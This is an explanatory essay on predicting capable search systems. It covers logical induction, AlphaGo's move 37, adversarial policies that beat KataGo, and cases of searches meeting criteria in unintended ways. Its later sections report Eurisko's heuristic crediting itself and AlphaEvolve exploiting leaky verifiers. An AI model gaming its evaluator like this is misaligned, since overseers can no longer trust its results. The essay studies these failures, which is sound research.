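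Coarse predictions can also be about the search itself, such as how long it will take. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, with the help of computers, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They needed a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one, and a proof that none can occur in a smallest map that requires five colours. The computer time for testing an arrangement grew fourfold with each country added to the ring around it. Even if testing an arrangement with a ring of 14 countries took only 25 minutes, testing one with a ring of 18 would take more than 100 hours, and testing a thousand of that size would take over 11 years.

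Appel and Haken recall that when they began in 1972, they first tried to find out whether the search was feasible. Testing the arrangements to make this estimate would have taken longer than the search itself was expected to take, so they relied on three easily spotted warning signs that the mathematician Heinrich Heesch had noticed. No arrangement with any of these features had ever passed the test, though nobody had proved that none could. A restricted version of the problem needed only 47 arrangements, with no ring larger than 16, and they guessed that the full problem might be 50 times more unwieldy. They later called this guess a bit optimistic, but it was good enough to justify going on. The proof took 1,200 hours of computer time and needed no ring larger than 14.

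They did less well at predicting what their program would do. At first they could always foresee how its analyses would go, but by 1975 it was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than those they would have tried.

### Probabilities for unproved claims

Heesch's warning signs gave Appel and Haken reason to bet on mathematical facts that nobody had proved. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such bets, because it presupposes logical omniscience. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so anyone who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

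The British statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. He later used the term dynamic probability for a probability that can change through thinking alone, without any new observation. Suppose a chess player gives a move a 60 per cent chance of winning and lowers this to 40 per cent after ten minutes of analysis. The player has only worked out more of what already followed from the position. Good and others proposed weaker rules for people who can't work out every implication, such as one that applies only after someone has proved that A implies B. But this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found.

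Garrabrant and colleagues approach that question through an imaginary stock market. Each sentence φ in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, a reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ), which we read as its probability for φ. Meanwhile, a slower deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n symbols.

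A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each ξ is the number of shares to buy, or to sell if it is negative, and each bracket is a share's payout minus its price. Each ξ may depend on all prices up to day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in trading. One simple strategy is to buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sell the other, since the two must be worth the same.

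A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. We value its shares each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far.

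Traders' strategies must be continuous because some sentences are about the market itself. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true and a trader profits by buying, while at 60 cents it is false and the trader profits by selling. A trader that could switch abruptly at 50 cents might trade at every price, but if its strategy is continuous, there must be a price in between at which it doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can't profit.

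If about a tenth of the claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" are true for very large n, and no efficient method predicts which, their prices must approach 10 cents well before the deductive process reaches those digits. If the prices stayed near 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, pay out a dollar on about one in ten, and gain an average of 5 cents per share. If the prices stayed near 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying.

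A market that paid out only when someone found a proof would measure whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the logical induction framework avoids this problem, and that even a sentence nobody can prove or refute may have a probability above zero.

The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit. If we changed all the prices on the first million days, the market would still meet the criterion. So we can't use the criterion alone to determine how probable Goldbach's conjecture is today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, that the algorithm wastes computing resources, and that it doesn't choose which questions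 to work on.

No computable method can both assign probabilities that are consistent in the limit and become certain of every true claim about all numbers as it checks more and more cases. That Antihydra never halts is a claim about all numbers. A model that treats Antihydra's sequence as a random walk puts the chance that it ever halts below 1 in 10^200,000,000, but Blanchard and colleagues warn that such models can mislead. A bad one can give a machine a 100 per cent chance of halting when there is a proof that it never halts.

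### Is advanced AI unpredictable in principle?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.
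2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. This would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. That contradicts the definition, so no person can make such predictions.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* applies similar reasoning to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

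Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as related results, but his proof doesn't use them. His proof would apply equally to people, such as a club player trying to predict a grandmaster. Superior intelligence isn't the only source of unpredictability. According to Arbital, a program that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them if it searches among possibilities they find hard to handle.

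Predicting all of a program's decisions plausibly requires a person to be as smart as the program, but only if they have to rely on their own judgement and have no more time than the program. Otherwise, they could predict the decisions by running a copy of the program, or by working through its code on paper for a thousand years, without being as smart as it is. Even with this restriction, it follows only that nobody can predict every decision of a program smarter than they are. A club player can't foresee all of a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster will take an undefended queen. In a simple enough domain, people may be at no disadvantage. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

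Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this concession. He also quotes people who are more optimistic about prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable, and that their builders' values might indicate what sort of world the agents would bring about. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Both could be right even if Yampolskiy's proof is sound, because their claims concern broad outcomes, not each action.

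Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. This follows only if it is impossible to guarantee anything about a system without predicting what it will do. In support, he quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed that it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. Their claim is right if it means that no single method works for all algorithms, but it is wrong about many individual algorithms. The Busy Beaver group proved that 133,005,895 machines never halt, which they could not have learned just by running them. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't address whether people could state precisely what it means for a large AI system to be safe and then prove that a particular system meets this definition.

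## Predicting the outcome without predicting the steps

Someone watching a modern chess program play a human cannot say exactly where it will move next, but can be fairly sure that it will win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about a capable system's next steps and confidence about the outcome. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as we become more confident that a chess program is strong, we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

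The term comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. An author can say that a character is brilliant and wins in the end, but also has to invent the brilliant steps.

### The argument, and a random player

The argument for Vingean uncertainty starts from the same point as Yampolskiy's proof. A player who could predict every move of a stronger program, without a computer's help and in time to use the predictions, could play as well as the program, so a weaker player can't predict every move. But someone who knows how the program's games usually end can still expect it to win. This expectation is inferred from past games, so it can be wrong even if the argument about moves is sound.

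A weaker player may still guess many of a stronger player's moves correctly. To build the Go program *AlphaGo*, Google's research company DeepMind first trained a neural network on 30 million moves from experts' games. The network learned to predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, up from the previous record of 44 per cent. If its guesses succeeded independently of one another, it would get ten in a row right about once in 280 attempts, and one wrong guess can lose a game. Silver (2016) describes a second stage of training, which adjusted the network towards winning instead of predicting people's moves accurately.

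Unpredictable moves alone don't give us a reason to expect a player to win. Suppose that at each turn we assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary player picks its own move at random using those probabilities. On any single turn, we are equally unsure which move each player will make. But we expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose, because the random player will sooner or later pick a move that loses a piece for nothing.

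This is possible only because we are not logically omniscient. Someone who could follow every line of play to its end would know which moves win, and would no longer give Deep Blue and the random player the same probabilities. The rest of us have to base our expectation about the result on something else, such as the program's record. That expectation also affects how we interpret surprising moves. If Deep Blue makes a move we thought unlikely, it has probably found something we missed, whereas an unlikely move from the random player is probably a blunder.

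### Putting numbers on the outcome

Chess ratings turn a record of past results into an expectation about the next game. In the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by d rating points has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the players are equal, d = 0 and E = 0.5. For a lead of 400 points, E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points, E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula uses no information about moves, so a person who knows only the two ratings can apply it without knowing how to play.

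Deep Blue is the usual example of Vingean uncertainty, but the result of its most famous match was hard to predict. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, as *Chess and Informatics* records. That score, 0.58 per game, corresponds to a rating lead of only about 58 Elo points. Kasparov had also won their 1996 match by 4 to 2, according to a comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue*. A spectator in 1997 therefore had good reason to be unsure of both the next move and the result. Modern programs fit the argument better, as Arbital notes that they play much better chess with much less computing power.

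The formula also assumes that one number can describe a player's strength. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, then A should score 0.99 against C. This rule fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. A rating is also a poor guide to results against opponents unlike those it came from. Before AlphaGo faced top human players, it won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. This corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points, but people were still unsure how AlphaGo would do against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two equal chances. AlphaGo won the match in March 2016 by four games to one, and Google wrote that this surprised everyone, including its own team.

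### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, in a fairly open area just below one of Lee's white stones. Go players call this a shoulder hit. Players usually fight for the corners and edges first, because territory there is the most valuable. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan recalls in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that he first took the shoulder hit for a beginner's move that would let White secure the whole right side.

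Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, according to *From games to biology and beyond* by Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some people suspected a glitch. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. He also found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the black stones already on the board. Lee left his chair and, according to Regan, used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying.

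Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, reviewed the program's calculations after the game, and Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to those calculations. The figure is therefore a model's estimate of how humans play, rather than a count of how often people had played the move in such positions.

AlphaGo could choose a move that it rated very unlikely for a human because its search also estimated each move's chance of winning. The estimate of what people would play steered the search towards familiar moves. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. This value came partly from a second network, which predicted the winner, and partly from quick simulated games played to the end. The search also involved random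 sampling, so even a copy of AlphaGo might have chosen a different move.

People studied the match for years afterward. In July 2016 the DeepMind researcher Aja Huang announced special commentaries on the games (American Go E-Journal, *Fan Hui 2P*, 2016). Fan Hui wrote commentary in *Challenge Match*, with analysis by the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Google DeepMind (2017) then reviewed AlphaGo's strategic and tactical innovations, which players had begun to try for themselves.

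Accounts differ on how much this famous move contributed to the win. Hassabis calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Regan denies that it won the game and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. But Lee said after the game that he had never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

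There is better evidence that the move was good than that it was decisive. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) includes an analysis by KataGo, a later Go program, which would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere first and then played the same move. This is some evidence that the move was good, though KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo and could share some of its errors.

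Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own, move 78 of the fourth game, which Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance. AlphaGo had won the first three games and was leading in this one, but it responded badly and lost. Those three wins gave no sign of the position in which it would fail. That June, Huang said the team had fixed the weakness.

### What the prediction depends on

An observer needs to know what outcome a system optimizes for before expecting it to win. In chess and Go, the rules define that outcome, at least for a program trained on the official result. In other domains, the designer may have written a success criterion that differs from what people wanted, and a capable system will then reach a different outcome from the one they expect.

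An observer can predict an outcome without understanding the method that produces it. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They would not recognise it as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. But if they had good evidence that its makers could cool houses, they could predict that the house would become cool, and check by going inside.

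The system must also be competent in the situations that come up, and its opponents must resemble those it has already met. These conditions are connected because an opponent can choose which situations come up. Ordinary opponents try to play well, so they lead a program into positions that good players reach. An opponent that tries only to beat this one program may look for positions where the program plays badly.

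### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, and used only the adversary's moves as training data. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights. It started from random play and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

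The researchers trained their first adversary with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass couldn't change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

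They repeated the training against the protected version, this time with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary exploited a different weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones, so researchers call attempts to exploit this "cyclic attacks". The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unprotected version playing with 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

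More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often lowered this estimate only one move before the adversary captured the group.

The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3 per cent of games, but it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this rock-paper-scissors pattern. A 97.3 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over KataGo, so the amateurs who beat the adversary would also have to be stronger than KataGo, which is in fact far stronger than professionals.

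People can exploit the weakness without a computer's help during the game. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's years of success against ordinary opponents were therefore little help in predicting how it would do against the adversary.

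### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network with 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move.

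In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks that had more than twice as much of this training. They found a new cyclic attack on the December 2023 network, which succeeded less often as KataGo searched more, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then loses the game. An adversary that exploited it won 91 per cent of games against the December network with 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but another cyclic adversary then won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

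For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

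The third defence tested whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. Most strong Go programs use these networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead. It won two of three games against professionals, but a cyclic adversary beat it too. The researchers now suspect the self-play training that these programs share, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about certain positions.

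| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by a cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
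| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries differ between rows, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December 2023 and May 2024. It also doesn't show how networks released since then would do. But every defence failed against an adversary trained to get around it, and most of the reliable attacks were variants of the same cyclic attack. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. In their arms race, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

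### Which predictions survive

We can still predict that KataGo will beat almost any person who plays ordinary Go and doesn't know about the attacks. We can also predict from the measured win rates that the adversary will usually beat the 2022 network, as long as neither program changes. Both predictions are about opponents like those in past games, and we can make them without predicting any individual move.

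We can't conclude that KataGo will beat everyone who is weaker than it at ordinary Go. That claim covers all opponents, so it needs different evidence from a claim about typical ones. Such evidence exists for checkers, because Schaeffer's team worked out how to get at least a draw whatever the opponent plays, and a program that follows their solution can't lose. Nobody has a comparable result for Go on the full board. Wang and colleagues observe that perfect play there is out of reach, so every practical program must have weak spots.

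The KataGo studies also weaken the rule that a strong program's surprising move is probably a good one. Some spectators mistook AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder. A spectator who remembers that error might think KataGo is making a deep sacrifice by giving up two stones, when it is making a mistake. To judge the move without analysing the position, the spectator would need to know whether the game still resembles the games that showed KataGo to be strong.

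Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but they chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was far better than people at Go, and it had trained by playing against an opponent that was trying to win.

### Approving a successor

Vinge's Principle states that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital applies this to agents that build other agents or modify their own code. Such an agent must approve the design of a more capable successor without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what internal states it will pass through or what it will do. An agent that could work all this out in advance would have little need for the successor.

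They therefore have to approve it on the basis of general statements. "The successor will take action a" is no use to them, because they don't know which action it will take. They need a statement of the form

for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a meets condition C.

In the theory of tiling agents, which studies agents that build successors, this becomes a rule that the successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers such as "for every" and "there is". Proofs that certain Busy Beaver machines never halt have a similar form. They show, without listing the steps, that no step leads out of a set of configurations.

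The rule against early passing in KataGo is a small example. Wang and colleagues didn't know which moves the protected program would make, but they could be sure it would never lose by passing too soon, because the rule applied in every position. The first adversary could not beat the protected program. The second adversary won without ever using the passing trick, because condition C covered passing but not the safety of KataGo's groups.

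## Results that meet the stated criterion and miss the intention

The rule against early passing did what Wang and colleagues wrote it to do, and KataGo still lost. Success criteria can fail in the same way. A designer writes a test for some purpose and assumes that whatever passes the test will serve that purpose. This may be true of every candidate the designer thought of, but a search program evaluates candidates only by the test. It may generate kinds of candidate that the designer never considered, and for those nobody has checked whether passing the test serves the purpose.

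People fill gaps in a stated criterion without noticing. A programmer asked to write a sorting routine knows that the output should contain the same numbers as the input, even if the instructions mention only their order. A search program applies this requirement only if someone has built it into the test or the way the program generates candidates.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that Thompson presented in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses one of the chip's cells in a few nanoseconds, while one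 cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose configuration was fully specified by a string of 1,800 bits. The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each. The bigger the difference between the averages for the two tones, the higher the score. The program then kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones from the higher scorers, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. The search ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

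None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it without any visible fault. Thompson then looked for cells whose output he could fix at a constant value without affecting the result. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path by which they could influence the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, while fixing another in the bottom right badly damaged the circuit's performance. A popular version of the story differs from Thompson's paper in claiming that the circuit had 37 gates, five of them unconnected, and stopped working without those five.

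The manufacturer intended the cells to work as logic gates, which output 0 or 1. But they consist of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously, and neighbouring cells can affect each other slightly through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Engineers follow design rules that let them ignore these effects. Thompson's search did not follow these rules, so it kept any circuit that scored well, whatever the physical cause.

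The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect in the new corner, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

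Whether this result misses the intention depends on whose intention we mean. Thompson wanted to see what a search could do without the engineers' rules, and he got a remarkably small circuit. A manufacturer would want a circuit that works on every chip and in every room, but the score measured performance on only one chip in one laboratory.

### What the later analysis explained

In a further analysis published in 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell found that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse, a stretch during which the input is high. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, every part of the circuit settles into a fixed state. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output shows whether the pulse was long or short, so something keeps track of the time while the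 circuit is inactive.

The researchers never identified the mechanism. They looked for tiny signals circulating unnoticed and found none, and they also ruled out heating. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of electric charge in parts of a chip.

Thompson and Layzell did explain how the rest of the circuit turns this small effect into a steady output. The signals involved depend on precise delays, and the unconnected cells, which lie on or beside the signals' paths, fine-tune the timing. Nobody can explain the circuit's timing, but Thompson and Layzell also showed that every pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, so it is unlikely to work for months and then suddenly malfunction.

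### The oscillator that received radio

Layzell also tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that ten of his 20 runs succeeded, with frequencies within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope and found that they were not oscillating stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

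To receive these signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The search found both in the test equipment. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the necessary resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone held a hand near them.

The score depended on the output signal's strength, its steadiness and how close its frequency was to the target. Layzell measured these 20 times over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that short time to score well. The score did not depend on where the signal came from, although an engineer would assume that an oscillator has to produce its own.

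Layzell rewarded strong signals, even if they were only noise, because his first trials had rewarded only oscillation. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. Thompson's early attempts had failed for a similar reason. They recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. Designers often have to reward partial progress to get a search started, but a candidate can then earn that reward without making further progress towards the goal.

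Other circuits relied on equipment in the laboratory. One worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it used the instrument as a path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

### An empty list and a somersault

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary search. Lehman and colleagues chose these from 90 submissions to a call for anecdotes, so we can't infer from them how often such results occur. The researchers' impression is that the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they actually selected.

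GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list. The changed program passed every test because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

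In the second case, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and at first he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. To correct this, he picked out the block that started closest to the ground and scored each creature by how high that block rose. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first. As it turned over, the foot swung high into the air, which met the new criterion without a jump.

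### Eurisko's fleets and its most successful heuristic

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, the successor to his mathematics program AM, searched for new heuristics as well as new designs. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design warship fleets within a fixed budget. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, he gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts, such as Acceleration and Meson Gun. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles and settled on a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships. Lenat won the tournament with it, and won again with Eurisko the following year after the organisers changed the rules.

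Eurisko's fleets met the tournament's requirement by winning under its rules, but they would have been less useful for learning how to design a navy. Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game's simulation of combat rather than general principles of fleet design.

Eurisko gave each of its heuristics a worth score, which went up when the heuristic helped to make a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly rose almost to the top of the scale, and at first he couldn't see why. Whenever the program made a highly rated discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The score was supposed to measure how much a heuristic contributed, but it only measured how much credit was recorded for it.

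Nobody knows exactly how much of the winning fleet was Eurisko's work. Lenat credited himself with 60 per cent and the program with 40. He never released the code, and some people came to doubt the whole story. After he died in 2023, people found code for AM and Eurisko in archives of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The find shows that Eurisko existed, and programmers can now study its heuristics. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, which reports the find, has a question mark after "Traveller" in its full title, which suggests that the code used for that game may be missing. Even complete code would not show how to divide the credit, because it would not record what Lenat changed between runs.

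### AlphaEvolve and the leaky verifier

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs an evolutionary search over computer programs, using language models to write the altered versions. The evaluator, a program normally written by the user, contains the success criterion. It runs each candidate program and scores the result.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests the system on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of them, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. In search mode, each evolving program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for an object better than the best one so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. In generalizer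 mode, the system has to write one program that works for every size of the problem.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases, and fell short on some. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists among AlphaEvolve's successes an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system is built to find such arrangements, and proving that no better one exists is a separate task.

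One of its discoveries concerns Kakeya sets. Take a prime number p and do arithmetic with only the numbers 0 to p − 1, starting again at 0 after p − 1. There are p³ points with three such coordinates. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the challenge is to use as few points as possible. For every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

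p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The improvement was small, because the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and was only less exact about the rest. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived formulas for the sizes of such sets, and in one case a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

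User hints made a large difference. In a related problem about Nikodym sets in the plane, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets well above the best known size. When the researchers told it that a smaller size was possible, but not how to reach it, the system soon found sets close to that size and eventually matched it. Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts in a problem always got better results from the system than other users did.

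They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was a leaky verifier, an evaluator that accepts some candidates it should reject. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1. A computer can't test infinitely many points, so a simple evaluator might test only 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at each of these points but −1 halfway between them. A person choosing a function for other reasons would be unlikely to pick this one, but a search will tend to keep functions like it if going below zero between the test points improves the score.

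Another cause was that some set-ups relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. Even without a loophole, the search sometimes moved towards trivial solutions. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of verifier strongly affects the quality of the system's results.

### Does a stronger search make this more likely?

Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that it does. He used Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio as examples of what even simple searches can produce. His argument has roughly these steps:

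1. The user of a search program writes a formal criterion and accepts a candidate that meets it.
2. Some candidates meet the criterion in ways that the user did not intend and would not want.
3. A more powerful search reaches more candidates, including more that people would never have thought of.
4. A more powerful search is therefore more likely to return a result that meets the criterion and defeats its purpose.

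The first premise describes how people use these programs, though they may inspect the result before accepting it. The cases above support the second. The third is nearly the definition of a powerful search. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because a stronger search also finds more of the solutions people want. The conclusion does follow if the unwanted candidates score higher or are easier to find.

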